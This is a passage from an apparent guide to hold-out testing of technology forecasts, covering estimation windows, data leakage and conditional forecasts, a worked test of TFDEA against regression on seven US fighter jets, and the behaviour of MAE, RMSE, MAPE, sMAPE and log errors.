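More data help if the rate of progress is constant. In the formula above, the average squared error at ten years is $30K^2$ when the forecaster estimates the drift from five yearly changes, but only $13K^2$ with 33 changes. If the rate has changed, old data pull the estimate towards a rate that no longer applies, and a shorter window may do better. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of different lengths and found that errors fell as the windows grew, about as much as expected if the rate were constant. They concluded that forecasters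 should use the longest window available, though they left open whether longer records would reveal a limit.

They still used only six values for most of their tests, because a short window leaves more years to forecast. This was sensible for testing their error formula, but a forecaster with the full record should expect smaller errors than those tests produced.

A fixed-length window also makes forecasts from different origins easier to compare. In the example with 20 values, a growing window has ten values at the first origin and 15 at the last origin that allows a five-year forecast. The extra data alone should reduce the average squared error by about 13%, and a tester could mistake that drop for the technology becoming more predictable.

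A tester who is unsure about the window length can try several, provided the report includes the results for all of them. Inoue and Rossi (2011) developed formal tests for this purpose in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*. Competing techniques should also be fitted to the same data. Armstrong criticises a 1990 study that gave the researchers' own model 28 observations and its rival only two.

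### Whether to re-estimate at each origin

In Tashman's terms, *updating* a model means giving it the newest data as a starting point while keeping its old parameters, whereas *recalibrating* it means estimating the parameters again.

In the lamp example, the growth rate from years 1 to 5 was 18.9%. When the forecast origin moves to year 7, updating keeps that rate but starts from the year 7 value of 106, which gives a forecast of 126.1 for year 8. Recalibrating also replaces the rate with the one from years 1 to 7, 17.6%, which gives 124.7. The true value was 119, so recalibrating helped slightly, but most of the improvement over the original forecast of 134.5 came from the later starting point.

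Tashman recommends recalibrating the model. This takes very little computation for a simple trend but can take a lot for a large machine-learning model, and retail forecasters have studied how often it is worth doing. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) treats the question as a trade-off between accuracy and stable forecasts. The test should re-estimate the model as often as the forecaster will in practice. If a ministry will re-estimate its model only every five years, a test that does so every year will overstate the model's accuracy.

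### How later information gets in

Even with a clean split by date, information from after the origin can influence the forecasts. This is called *leakage*, and it usually makes a technique look better than it is.

Data preparation is a common way for later information to leak into a test. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against smoothing or rescaling a whole series before splitting it. If the tester replaces each lamp value with a three-year average centred on that year, the value for year 5 becomes the average of 69, 80 and 94. The 94 comes from year 6, which is supposed to be hidden. To check for such leaks, the tester can replace the hidden values with arbitrary numbers and run the procedure again. If the forecasts change, the procedure is using hidden data.

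That check can't detect a leak through the tester's own choices. Someone who has seen the lamps' improvement slow after year 5 may decide to fit an S-curve, even though the software then fits it using only years 1 to 5. The same kind of leak occurred in Clark's simulations when the search for variables used all 120 observations. A choice is suspect if nobody can justify it with evidence available at the origin. The tester can prevent this leak by using a fixed rule to make the choice again at each origin, with only earlier data.

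Revised data are harder to spot, because the dates look right. Armstrong describes a 1986 report to the US Congress that estimated that the richest 0.5% of families held 25% of the country's wealth in 1963 and 35% in 1983. The 1983 figure was later corrected to 27%, because one respondent's wealth had been recorded as $200 million instead of $2 million. Extending a straight line through the two figures to 2003 gives 45% with the original data and 29% with the corrected data. A hindcast that used the corrected data would test a forecast that nobody could have made when the report came out. The tester should use the figures as first published, or at least compare them with the current ones for a few years to see how large the revisions are.

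Records may also exist only for technologies that succeeded. Analysts have more reason to collect 30 years of prices for a product that people still buy than for one that disappeared after five. Farmer and Lafond chose their data mainly by availability, then dropped 13 of 66 technologies because their full records did not show a statistically significant improvement. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14% a year. They wanted to study improving technologies, but a forecaster at an early origin could not have known which ones would qualify. Their results therefore apply to technologies that turned out to improve, and may understate the risk of extrapolating an early fall in costs that later stops. They repeated their analysis on random halves of the remaining 53 technologies, but this can't reveal a bias that affects the whole set.

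*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes the same problem in retail. Even good forecasts will look too low if they are checked only on the best-selling products, because some of those products sold better than anyone could have expected. If a dataset contains no failures or stalled technologies, someone probably selected it by outcome.

Looking at the hidden data repeatedly also leaks information. *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation* (Hansen and Timmermann, 2012) shows that trying several places to split the record and then choosing one, the practice Diebold warned about, can greatly distort the rate of false alarms. *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a group that trains a model on data from 2000 to 2020 and reports good results for 2021 to 2025. A funder pays to distribute the forecasts,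 which then turn out to be much worse than the evaluation suggested. The paper recommends that developers disclose any model selection or tuning they did on the test data. If a team cannot say how many versions it scored on the hidden years, readers should treat the score as optimistic.

Testing forecasts on past events can give results similar to testing them in real time. Some critics of the M-Competition, a 1982 comparison of forecasting methods on 1,001 series, objected that the withheld events had already happened. Its organiser, Spyros Makridakis, then ran another competition in real time and reached similar findings. Armstrong takes this as support for testing extrapolation methods on withheld data, but he is more cautious about expert judgment because experts find it difficult to ignore outcomes they already know.

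### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

An *unconditional forecast* uses only information available at the forecast origin, while a *conditional forecast* also takes some later input as given. Lafond and colleagues tested Wright's law with forecasts conditional on later production, a practice they describe as common.

The difference can be large. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts a technology's cost by 20%, a planner who expects three doublings in ten years will forecast a cost of 51% of today's. If Wright's law holds perfectly but cumulative production doubles only once, the cost will be 80% of today's. A conditional test would show no error, but the planner's forecast would be too low by more than a third.

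Conditional tests are still useful. Armstrong recommends them for judging forecasts of a policy's effects, since a model of what a price cut will do should not be marked down because management cancelled the cut. Similarly, a government deciding whether to subsidise solar panels wants to know how extra production would affect costs. But a conditional score for Wright's law is not directly comparable with an unconditional score for Moore's law, which needs only the date. For a fair comparison, the tester should also run Wright's law with production forecasts made at each origin. The tester should label a forecast as conditional if it uses any input dated after the origin.

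### Separate data for choosing and for testing

A forecaster who wants to compare several techniques and then report the winner's accuracy needs more than two sets of data, because of the winner's curse. The usual solution is to split the data three ways, with *fitting data* to estimate each technique, *selection data* to choose among them, and *final test data* to score the chosen one once.

*Wind Speed Forecasting Using a Spatio-Temporal Hybrid Model* (2026) combines a similar split with rolling origins. It uses 1,818 days of data and five origins. At the first origin, days 1 to 80 are for training, days 81 to 100 for calibration and days 101 to 110 for testing. By the last origin, the training period has grown to 1,447 days and the calibration period to 361, but the test period is still ten days.

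Technology records are rarely long enough to split into separate periods for fitting, choosing and testing techniques. A forecaster with 20 yearly values could fit techniques to the first ten, choose between them on the next five and test the winner on the last five. But at a five-year horizon, that leaves one forecast for choosing and one for testing. If data on many technologies are available, it is better to choose the technique on one group of technologies and test it on another. A forecaster with data on only one technology can commit to a single technique from the start, so that no selection data are needed.

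Another solution is to make the choice of curve part of the technique. The rule might be "compare these three curves on the last five years before the origin and use the best one". The tester then applies the whole rule at every origin, so the measured errors include any error added by sometimes choosing the wrong curve.

Farmer and Lafond fitted one parameter to the same hold-out errors they used to test their forecasts. This parameter, the correlation between successive shocks, affects the width of their error bars but not their central forecasts. Estimates from the individual records averaged 0.25, but this value made the predicted errors too small, so they chose 0.63, which best matched the actual hold-out errors. They argue that estimating one parameter from more than 6,000 forecasts is fairly safe, and the single value did match the errors well at 20 different horizons. But many of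 those forecasts overlap, and the overall width of the error bars still needs to be tested on technologies that were not used to choose the value.

### Before and after the test

Most of these leaks are easier to prevent if the tester writes down the design before computing any errors. Armstrong recommends fixing the criteria in advance because people tend to reject evidence against their views and may change the criteria to suit their forecast. The written plan should list the data, the techniques, the origins, the horizons, the estimation window and the main error measure. It stops the tester from quietly changing the design after a disappointing result, though for a hindcast it can't prove that the tester had not already looked at the data, which are often public.

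The last step is to re-estimate the model on the full record. Farmer and Lafond used all 34 yearly values for their solar forecast to 2030, not just the latest six. For the lamps, using all eight years lowers the estimated growth rate from 18.9% to 16.9%.

Refitting should change only the parameters. If the forecaster also switches to a different curve, the hold-out score no longer applies to the technique in use. No withheld data remain to test the refitted forecast, so the forecaster should publish it with its date and wait for new data.

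### A short checklist

- Decide whether the claim concerns the future of known technologies or a technology with no record, and hide data accordingly.
- Score forecasts at the horizon that the decision requires, allowing for delays in publication.
- Use rolling origins where the record allows, and report how many spans do not overlap.
- Give every technique the same fitting data, and re-estimate as often as the real user will.
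- Change the hidden values and confirm that the forecasts stay the same.
- Check for revised figures, missing failures and inputs dated after the origin.
- Keep the final test data out of every choice, and count how often anyone has scored a technique on them.
- Write the plan first, report every result it calls for, then refit the chosen technique on the full record.

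## Absolute and squared errors, with a worked test on fighter aircraft

A hold-out test produces a list of forecast errors, which testers usually condense into one or two numbers. The three simplest summaries keep the errors in the units of the data. If a test has $n$ forecasts, and $e_i$ is the actual value minus the forecast value for forecast $i$, then

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum e_i, \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |e_i|, \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum e_i^2}$$

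*Bias* is the average error with its sign kept, so it shows whether forecasts run high or low. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the errors, regardless of sign. The *root mean squared error* (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, so it is in the original units. Sign conventions vary, but the textbook chapter *Error measures* subtracts the actual value from the forecast, so a positive bias there means forecasts were too high.

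The lamp forecasts had errors of −1.1, −7.1 and −15.5 lumens per watt, which give a bias of −7.9, an MAE of 7.9 and an RMSE of 9.9. Bias and MAE are the same size because all three forecasts were too high. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias but not in the MAE, so an unbiased forecast can still be inaccurate. In an example from *Error measures*, demand alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias and an MAE of 1, while a forecast that is always 0.5 too low is biased but has an MAE of 0.5.

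The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so one can calculate how much of a technique's error comes from forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.

### How one large miss affects each measure

Squaring gives large errors extra weight. In the lamp test, the year 8 forecast accounts for 65% of the total absolute error but 82% of the total squared error.

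A single miss can reverse a ranking. In the alternating example, the biased forecast is better on both measures. But if one of the ten actual values changes from 10 to 20, the constant forecast has the lower RMSE, 3.0 against 3.4, while the biased forecast still has the lower MAE, 1.5 against 1.8. Neither forecast predicted the jump, and the constant one did better on RMSE only because it happened to be 1.5 units closer that month.

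This sensitivity is useful when large errors do disproportionate harm. For example, a power company that can handle small forecast errors but has blackouts after a large one should use RMSE. If the harm is proportional to the size of the error, MAE is the natural choice.

Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, explains that RMSE suits normally distributed errors and MAE suits errors with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and more extreme values. This is because, in each case, the model with the lowest score is the one that makes the observed data most probable. Hodson traces the debate back more than two centuries. When the statistician Ronald Fisher showed in 1920 that squared errors were best for normal data, he let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute errors often worked better in practice, because real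 observations include outliers.

A handful of errors from a technology test is too few to identify the distribution they follow, but the ratio of RMSE to MAE shows how much they vary in size. The ratio is 1 when all the errors are the same size and about 1.25 for large samples of unbiased normal errors.

### Why MAE rewards the median and RMSE the mean

When an outcome is uncertain, the best single-number forecast depends on the error measure. Raising a forecast slightly reduces the absolute error if the outcome is higher than the forecast and increases it by the same amount if the outcome is lower. Raising it therefore reduces the expected absolute error until higher and lower outcomes are equally likely, which happens at the median.

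With squared errors, the distance between the forecast and the outcome matters as well. Raising the forecast reduces the squared error much more if the outcome is far above it than if it is just above. A small chance of a very high outcome therefore raises the best forecast, which is the mean.

Errors in technology forecasts are usually symmetrical only on a logarithmic scale, where a cost of twice the forecast is as likely as a cost of half the forecast. In dollars, the high outcomes are further from the forecast than the low ones, so the mean is higher than the median. Suppose the natural logarithm of a future cost is normally distributed around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of 1.65 of the forecast. The mean cost is then 13% above the median. Extending a trend on a logarithmic scale and converting the result back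 to dollars gives the median, which is the right forecast for MAE, so a forecaster judged on RMSE should add 13% to get the mean.

The choice between reporting the mean and the median sometimes makes little difference. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) gives the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 0.167 and a median of 0.120. Reporting the median instead of the mean lowers the expected absolute error from 0.195 to 0.192 and raises the expected squared error from 0.060 to 0.062.

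With more extreme skew, a foolish forecast can have a lower MAE than an expert one. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One imaginary forecaster, the expert, knew the process that generated the data and always forecast that day's true mean. Another forecast 0.05 every day. The expert's average squared error was much lower, at 5.07 against 7.61, but its average absolute error was slightly higher, at 0.97 against 0.96. Forecasting the median, which was less than half the mean, would have reduced the expert's absolute error to 0.86.

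Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a forecast should either announce the error measure in advance or ask for a specific quantity, such as the mean. Hewamalage and colleagues pass on related advice about fitting models, that it makes no sense to minimise squared errors if the final score will be MAE. Ordinary regression, the usual way to fit a technology trend, minimises squared errors.

### Why neither can be averaged over different units

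An MAE of 15 is excellent for a series that averages 2,000 and poor for one that averages 30. Averaging MAEs or RMSEs over technologies with different units is worse, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of unit. Suppose technique A misses a lamp's efficiency by 5 lumens per watt and a battery's capacity by 20 watt-hours per kilogram, while technique B misses both by 10. The average error is 12.5 for A and 10 for B, so B looks better. If the tester records the battery's capacity in watt-hours per gram instead, the averages become 2.51 and 5.005, and A looks better.

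A similar problem can arise within a single record. A 10% error in the cost of solar power was about 26 dollars a watt in 1956 and 8 cents a watt in 2013. If a tester rolls the origin through the whole record and averages the errors in dollars, the result will depend almost entirely on the early years.

Extra weight on large values is sometimes appropriate. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) defends absolute error for COVID-19 deaths, even though the largest US states dominate the average. It argues that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur deserves a larger penalty than forecasting 2 when 4 occur. That is reasonable for deaths, which add up across states, but much harder to defend for the cost of a watt. An error of one dollar in 1956 mattered no more than the same error in 2013, when a dollar was more than the entire cost.

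### A test on seven fighter jets

In *Predicting U.S. Jet Fighter Aircraft Introductions from 1944 to 1982*, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2006) ran a hold-out test that measured errors in years. They imagined a US defence analyst at the start of 1960 who has the specifications of seven future fighters and wants to know when each will first fly. The data came from a 1993 study by the technology forecaster Joseph Martino. They tested two techniques, both using the same four measures of each jet: top speed, flying hours between failures, payload, and the range of its missiles against targets beyond visual range.

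One technique was a regression that forecasts a new jet's date of first flight as a weighted sum of the four measures. In the published equation, the forecast date is 6.9 years later for each increase of Mach 1 (the speed of sound) and 4.0 years later for each extra flying hour between failures.

The other technique was *technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis*, or TFDEA, which measures how far a new jet is ahead of the best existing ones. It finds the weighted mix of existing jets that matches the largest possible share of the new jet's performance on all four measures at once. For the F-15, the best mix of pre-1960 jets reached 30%, so the F-15 counts as a 3.33-fold improvement. To estimate the pace of progress, TFDEA calculates how quickly newer designs overtook each jet that had been state of the art when it first flew. *Choosing Effective Dates From Multiple Optima in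 Technology Forecasting* (Lim, Anderson and Inman, 2014) lists six such rates for the early jets, which range from 2.6% to 12.4% a year and average 6.9%. At 6.9% a year, a 3.33-fold improvement takes $\ln 3.33 / \ln 1.069$, or about 18 years. The weighted average date of the jets in the mix was 1956, so the forecast for the F-15 is 1974.

The table shows the published dates for all seven jets. A positive error means that the jet flew later than forecast.

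| Jet | Actual first flight | TFDEA forecast | TFDEA error | Regression forecast | Regression error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 1964.04 | +2.96 | 1959.25 | +7.75 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 1977.02 | −6.02 | 1962.61 | +8.39 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 1978.02 | −7.02 | 1976.31 | −5.31 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 1973.97 | −1.97 | 1967.64 | +4.36 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 1971.81 | +2.19 | 1967.82 | +6.18 |
| F-18 | 1978 | 1976.36 | +1.64 | 1971.75 | +6.25 |
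| F-20 | 1982 | 1977.76 | +4.24 | 1975.10 | +6.90 |

TFDEA has an MAE of 3.7 years, compared with 6.4 for the regression. Their RMSEs are 4.2 and 6.6 years, respectively. The regression's MAE and RMSE are almost equal because its errors were similar for every jet, between four and nine years.

Most of the difference between the techniques comes from bias. The regression's forecast dates were on average 4.9 years too early, and TFDEA's were 0.6 years too late. Squared bias makes up 24.3 of the regression's mean squared error of 43.2. Without this bias, the regression's RMSE would be 4.3 years, close to TFDEA's 4.2. An analyst in 1960 could not have known how much bias to remove, so TFDEA's advantage was real. But a single misjudgement about the pace of progress can shift most of the forecasts in the same direction, so the seven errors are weaker evidence than seven independent trials.

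Both techniques predicted that the F-5E would fly several years later than it did. Its designers had achieved good values on the four measures by sacrificing flying range, which at 120 miles was the shortest of any jet in the data. Neither technique used flying range, so neither could account for this.

The regression predicted early 1959 for the F-4E, before the imaginary analyst's date of 1960, so anyone using the forecast then would have known it was wrong. Changing the predicted date to 1960 would have lowered the regression's MAE only slightly, to 6.3 years.

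### The regression's suspiciously good fit

Inman and colleagues report that the regression fitted its own data with an $R^2$ of 0.943 and a standard error of 3.2 years, about half its RMSE on the withheld jets. The reported fit can't come from early jets alone, so the gap between the two errors is not clear evidence of a close fit followed by poor forecasts.

They say they fitted the regression to 19 jets that first flew before 1960. With 19 jets and five coefficients, a standard error of 3.18 years means the squared residuals add up to 141. An $R^2$ of 0.943 means this is 5.7% of the total variation in the dates, so the squared distances of the dates from their average must add up to about 2,492. But for 19 dates between 1944 and 1959, that sum can't exceed 1,066, even if every jet first flew in either 1944 or 1959.

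Lim and colleagues list only 12 jets from before 1960. Adding the seven withheld jets makes 19, and the squared distances for their dates total 2,492. The published fit therefore almost certainly includes the jets the regression was supposed to forecast.

The forecasts seem to come from a different regression than the published one. Their squared errors total 303 for the seven withheld jets, while those of the published regression total only 141 for all 19 jets, so it could not have produced them. Inman and colleagues probably made the forecasts with a separate regression on the 12 early jets, as a fair test requires. If so, the forecasts are still less accurate than the fit, because the four measures explain the dates to within about three years when the regression includes the later jets, but the typical error is more than six years when it excludes them.

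### How strong the evidence for TFDEA is

Inman and colleagues give p-values of 7% for the difference in absolute errors and 13.7% for the difference in squared errors in their text, but 0.85% and 1.3% in their table. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the techniques were equally accurate.) A paired t-test on the published dates, which compares the two techniques jet by jet, supports the table's figures. The regression's absolute error was larger by 2.73 years on average, with a standard error of 0.84 years, and dividing the first by the second gives a t-statistic of 3.27. The squared errors give 2.92. Both t-statistics match the table.

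The larger p-values are left over from a conference paper, Inman, Anderson and Harmon (2005), *Improving Time to Market Forecasts*. That paper had the same regression forecasts but different TFDEA forecasts, whose MAE was 4.4 years.

TFDEA's forecasts can also change without any change in the data. For the F-14 and F-5E, several mixes of older jets give the same score but have different average dates. Lim and colleagues reran the test and found an MAE of 3.7 years when they always used the earliest date and 4.4 when they always used the latest. With no rule, the MAE was between 3.9 and 4.0, depending on the software. The dates published in 2006 match the earliest-date rule. With the latest-date rule, the paired t-statistic for absolute errors falls to 1.70 and the p-value rises to about 7%, so whether the result passes the usual 5% threshold depends on which rule is used for these two jets.

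Lim and colleagues point out that the earliest-date rule was the most accurate for both the withheld jets and a set of airliners, but they don't think two cases are enough to recommend it generally. Choosing the rule because of those scores would also mean using hold-out data to design the technique.

A forecaster deciding whether to use TFDEA wants to know how it will perform on other technologies, and seven jets from one country, split at one date, are a small sample for judging that. Armstrong lists a large sample of forecast errors among the generally accepted requirements for testing a method. Inman and colleagues argue that their results are compelling because the seven jets are a full population and not a sample. That is right if the aim is only to describe these seven jets, in which case no significance test is needed.

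The test also lacks a benchmark forecast. The imaginary analyst knows that the seven jets will be needed over the next 22 years, and could have guessed the midpoint, 1971, for all of them. That guess and TFDEA both have an MAE of 3.7 years, but TFDEA has a lower RMSE, 4.2 years against 5.3, mainly because the guess misses the F-20 by 11 years.

Both techniques used the later jets' true specifications, which an analyst in 1960 would not have had. These included flying hours between failures, which nobody can measure until a jet has flown. The forecasts are therefore conditional on those specifications. They estimate when a jet that good should appear, which is useful for checking whether a design target is realistic, but they don't show that anyone in 1960 could have forecast the F-16.

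The choice of the four measures also leaked information from the later jets. Martino had selected the measures from 17 candidates in a study of all the jets, including the seven later ones. He did so partly with stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables according to how much they improve the fit. Both techniques therefore probably looked better than they would have with measures chosen in 1960. The choice gives TFDEA no obvious advantage and may even have favoured the regression, since Martino chose the measures for a regression.

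The test provides some evidence that TFDEA dates fighters better than this regression when the specifications are known, but weak evidence that TFDEA forecasts well in general.

### Converting errors in years to errors in performance

Years are the same unit for every technology, so it may seem that testers could pool technologies by measuring all errors in years. But a year means much more progress in some technologies than in others. If performance improves at a constant rate $g$, an error of $d$ years corresponds to an error in performance by a factor of

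$$(1+g)^{d}$$

The table applies this formula to errors as large as the two techniques' MAEs.

| Improvement per year | Factor for a 3.7-year error | Factor for a 6.4-year error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 6.9% | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| 10% | 1.42 | 1.84 |
| 40% | 3.5 | 8.6 |

The 6.9% row uses TFDEA's estimate of annual progress in fighters. Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Technological change in U.S. jet fighter aircraft*, put progress at about 10% a year using hedonic pricing, which estimates the value of each characteristic from the prices of the aircraft. An error of 3.7 years corresponds to a 28% difference in performance at the 6.9% rate and 42% at the 10% rate.

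The error changes sign when it is converted from time to performance, because a predicted date that is too early corresponds to a performance forecast that is too high. The regression predicted that the F-18 would fly in late 1971, but it flew in 1978. At 6.9% a year, the best performance available in late 1971 would have been only about two-thirds of the F-18's.

The 0.21% row comes from airliners, which Lim and colleagues scored on range, passenger capacity, fuel efficiency, maximum speed and cruising speed. With the earliest-date rule, TFDEA dated the Boeing 787-9 to 2022, about nine years after the 2013 date in their data. At 0.21% a year, nine years of progress is a 2% gain in performance. The MAE was 5.2 years over four new airliners and 3.7 years for the fighters, but this is equivalent to a performance error of about 1% for the airliners and 28% for the fighters. Pooling the two tests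 in years would make TFDEA seem less accurate for airliners.

Errors in years are still the right measure when the decision is about timing. Bongers and Torres (2014), in *Measuring technological trends*, also used first-flight dates to compare US fighters with Soviet and Russian ones. They found that the US was ahead by about two years on average, and by about 20 years after the F-22. An analyst whose forecasts for individual jets are typically off by 3.7 years could not detect a two-year lead from one jet, but could easily detect a 20-year lead.

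A technology that never reaches the forecast level has no date to compare with the forecast. The lamp forecast for year 8 was 134.5 lumens per watt, and the actual value was 119. If the lamps keep improving at 12% a year, they will reach 134.5 about a year late. If they stall at 130, they will never reach it, although the forecast is only 3% higher. A tester who measures errors in years must either wait indefinitely or drop such cases, which excludes the forecasts that were most over-optimistic about timing. The fighter test includes only jets that eventually flew.

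## Percentage, logarithmic and scaled errors, and what each one rewards

A tester who wants to average errors over several technologies must first remove the units, or a few series with large numbers may decide the result. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) describes a case from the M-Competition. The econometrician Arnold Zellner claimed that a Bayesian method was the most accurate because it had the lowest RMSE. The statistician Chris Chatfield then showed that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE rankings.

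The usual remedies are to divide each error by the actual value, take the logarithm of the actual value divided by the forecast, or divide each error by the typical size of past changes or by the error of a benchmark forecast. These measures can rank the same techniques differently because each rewards a different kind of forecast.

### Percentage errors

With $y_i$ for the actual value and $f_i$ for the forecast, the *mean absolute percentage error* is

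$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{|y_i - f_i|}{y_i}$$

The lamp forecasts missed by 1.2%, 6.7% and 13.0%, so their MAPE is 7.0%. A manager can understand that figure without knowing what a lumen is, which probably explains why MAPE is popular. Gneiting cites three surveys of businesses and organisations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used absolute percentage errors.

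MAPE can become enormous when actual values are close to zero. In Gneiting's simulation of a volatile asset with many tiny daily values, the expert who knew the process had an average percentage error of about 26 million percent. A constant forecast of 0.0000000001 would have scored 100%. The cost of a technology rarely gets that close to zero, but its yearly growth rate often does, so MAPE is unsuitable for records converted to growth rates.

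Percentage errors also need a scale with a true zero, a point where there is none of the quantity. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* gives the example of temperature. If the forecast is 22°C and the actual temperature is 20°C, the error is 10%, but the same error is 5.3% in Fahrenheit.

Calendar years have the same problem. In the fighter test, TFDEA's dates were wrong by 3.7 years on average. Dividing each error by a date such as 1972 makes both methods look accurate, with a MAPE of 0.19% for TFDEA and 0.33% for the regression. Counting years from 1900 instead raises TFDEA's MAPE to 5.1%, and counting from 1960 raises it to 32%. The last figure is meaningful because it compares each error with the time between the forecast origin and the first flight, but the first two depend only on where the calendar starts.

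### Why MAPE favours low forecasts

MAPE penalises forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. In Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors*, the statistician Rob Hyndman repeats an example from Makridakis. If the actual value is 150 and the forecast is 100, the error is 33%, but if the actual value is 100 and the forecast is 150, the error is 50%. The error of a forecast that is too low cannot exceed 100% unless the forecast is negative, while the error of a forecast that is too high has no upper limit. The direction is easy to mix up, and Hyndman admits that he and Anne Koehler stated it the wrong way round in a 2006 paper.

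A forecaster can exploit this. Suppose a future cost is equally likely to be 50, 100 or 200. The table shows the expected score of three forecasts.

| Forecast | MAPE | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **41.7%** | 66.7 | 91.3 |
| 100 | 50.0% | **50.0** | 64.5 |
| 116.7 | 63.9% | 55.6 | **62.4** |

As the last section explained, MAE is lowest at the median and RMSE at the mean. MAPE is lowest at 50, the smallest possible outcome, because it divides each error by the actual value. A one-dollar error counts as 2% if the cost turns out to be 50, but only 0.5% if it turns out to be 200. The outcomes 50, 100 and 200 therefore have weights in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The best forecast is the weighted median, which is 50 because that outcome has more than half the total weight.

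Gneiting proves that, in general, the best forecast under MAPE is the median of a distribution whose density has been multiplied by $1/y$. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a guide to predicting infectious diseases, calls this target "rather exotic", and few people who ask for a forecast have it in mind.

The distortion grows with uncertainty. If the logarithm of a future cost is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is the median multiplied by $e^{-\sigma^2}$. For a random walk with yearly shocks of about 10% and drift estimated from ten yearly values, that forecast is 1% below the median one year ahead and 19% below it ten years ahead. MAPE is therefore a worse guide at the long horizons that technology forecasters care about.

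Tofallis (2015), in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy*, points out that a tester who uses MAPE to choose between methods will systematically pick those whose predictions are too low, even without trying to cheat. *Percentage and Relative Error Measures in Forecast Evaluation* found this with analysts' stock-price forecasts, where ways of combining the forecasts that always gave a figure below the mean or median generally had better percentage errors.

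### The choice of unit can reverse the verdict

MAPE tends to favour low forecasts, which are optimistic for cost but pessimistic for performance. It may therefore favour optimists or pessimists depending on whether the tester expresses the same data as cost or performance.

Suppose a product costs $100, and technique X had forecast $50 while technique Y had forecast $160. X has the lower percentage error, 50% against 60%. In units per thousand dollars, the actual value is 10, and the forecasts are 20 for X and 6.25 for Y. X's error is now 100% and Y's is 37.5%, so Y has the lower error.

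Dollars per watt and watts per dollar are equally correct, and technologists use both. A ranking of forecasting techniques should therefore not depend on which unit a database uses.

The percentage error in units per dollar equals the error in cost divided by the *forecast* cost. This measure, which Gneiting calls the relative error, favours high forecasts as strongly as MAPE favours low ones. When costs of 50, 100 and 200 are equally likely, the best forecast under it is 200. In Gneiting's simulation, a forecaster who predicted 5 every day, several times the typical value, had a lower average relative error (0.87) than the expert (0.97).

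### Symmetric MAPE

The *symmetric MAPE*, or sMAPE, divides by the average of the actual and forecast values:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum \frac{2\,|y_i - f_i|}{y_i + f_i}$$

This removes the imbalance in Makridakis's example, since swapping 100 and 150 leaves the error at 40%. X and Y also keep the same scores, 67% and 46%, in both units.

sMAPE gives different penalties to forecasts that miss by the same number of units above and below the actual value. Hyndman credits Paul Goodwin and Richard Lawton with pointing this out in 1999. If the actual value is 100, forecasts of 90 and 110 both have a percentage error of 10%, but sMAPE gives 10.5% to the low one and 9.5% to the high one. Hyndman thinks the argument over symmetry is not very useful, because whether a forecaster wants symmetry in units or in ratios depends on the problem.

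For technology forecasts, a more serious flaw is that sMAPE can't exceed 200% when the data and forecasts are positive, so it barely distinguishes between very large misses. A forecast that is too high by a factor of 100 scores 196%, and one too high by a factor of 1,000 scores 199.6%. Extending an exponential trend for decades can easily produce misses that large.

Published sMAPE figures also may not be comparable. Hyndman found several definitions that differ when values can be negative, and he could not reproduce the published results of the M3 forecasting competition with any of them. He sees little use for sMAPE except to compare a new method with those results.

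Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, goes further and calls sMAPE "either unnecessary or dangerous". sMAPE was attractive partly because it gives a value even when the actual figure is zero and MAPE is undefined. Kolassa points out that this value is always 200%, whatever the forecast. For a product that sells only occasionally, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE may be zero, which is useless for deciding how much to stock.

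### Log errors

The *log error* is

$$\ell_i = \ln\frac{y_i}{f_i}$$

The average of $\ell_i$ measures bias, and the average of $|\ell_i|$ measures the size of the errors. For the lamps, the log errors are −0.012, −0.065 and −0.122. Their average size is 0.066, so the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of $e^{0.066} \approx 1.07$.

Switching from cost to units per dollar changes the sign of a log error but not its size. The size is 0.69 for X (a factor of 2) and 0.47 for Y (a factor of 1.6), so Y is the better technique on this measure whichever unit the tester uses. For positive data, each term in sMAPE equals $200\tanh(|\ell_i|/2)$, which rises almost in proportion to the size of the log error when errors are small and flattens out toward 200 when they are large. The log error has the same useful symmetry as sMAPE but no upper limit.

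Log errors suit technology data because shocks to cost and performance tend to be proportional. In Tofallis's simulations, which multiplied each value by a random factor, the log of predicted over actual was far better than MAPE at selecting the right model. He also proves that minimising squared log errors predicts the geometric mean, which for outcomes of 50, 100 and 200 is 100, the same as the median. Forecasters usually fit an exponential trend by regression on logarithms, which minimises squared log errors, so they can fit and score the trend by the same measure.

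Some readers find logarithms hard to interpret. A report from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Alternatives to accuracy and bias metrics based on percentage errors*, recommends a measure called the median symmetric accuracy, which converts the typical log error back into a percentage:

$$100\left(e^{\,\text{median}\,|\ell_i|} - 1\right)$$

For the lamps this gives 6.7%. A score of 100% means that half the forecasts were within a factor of two.

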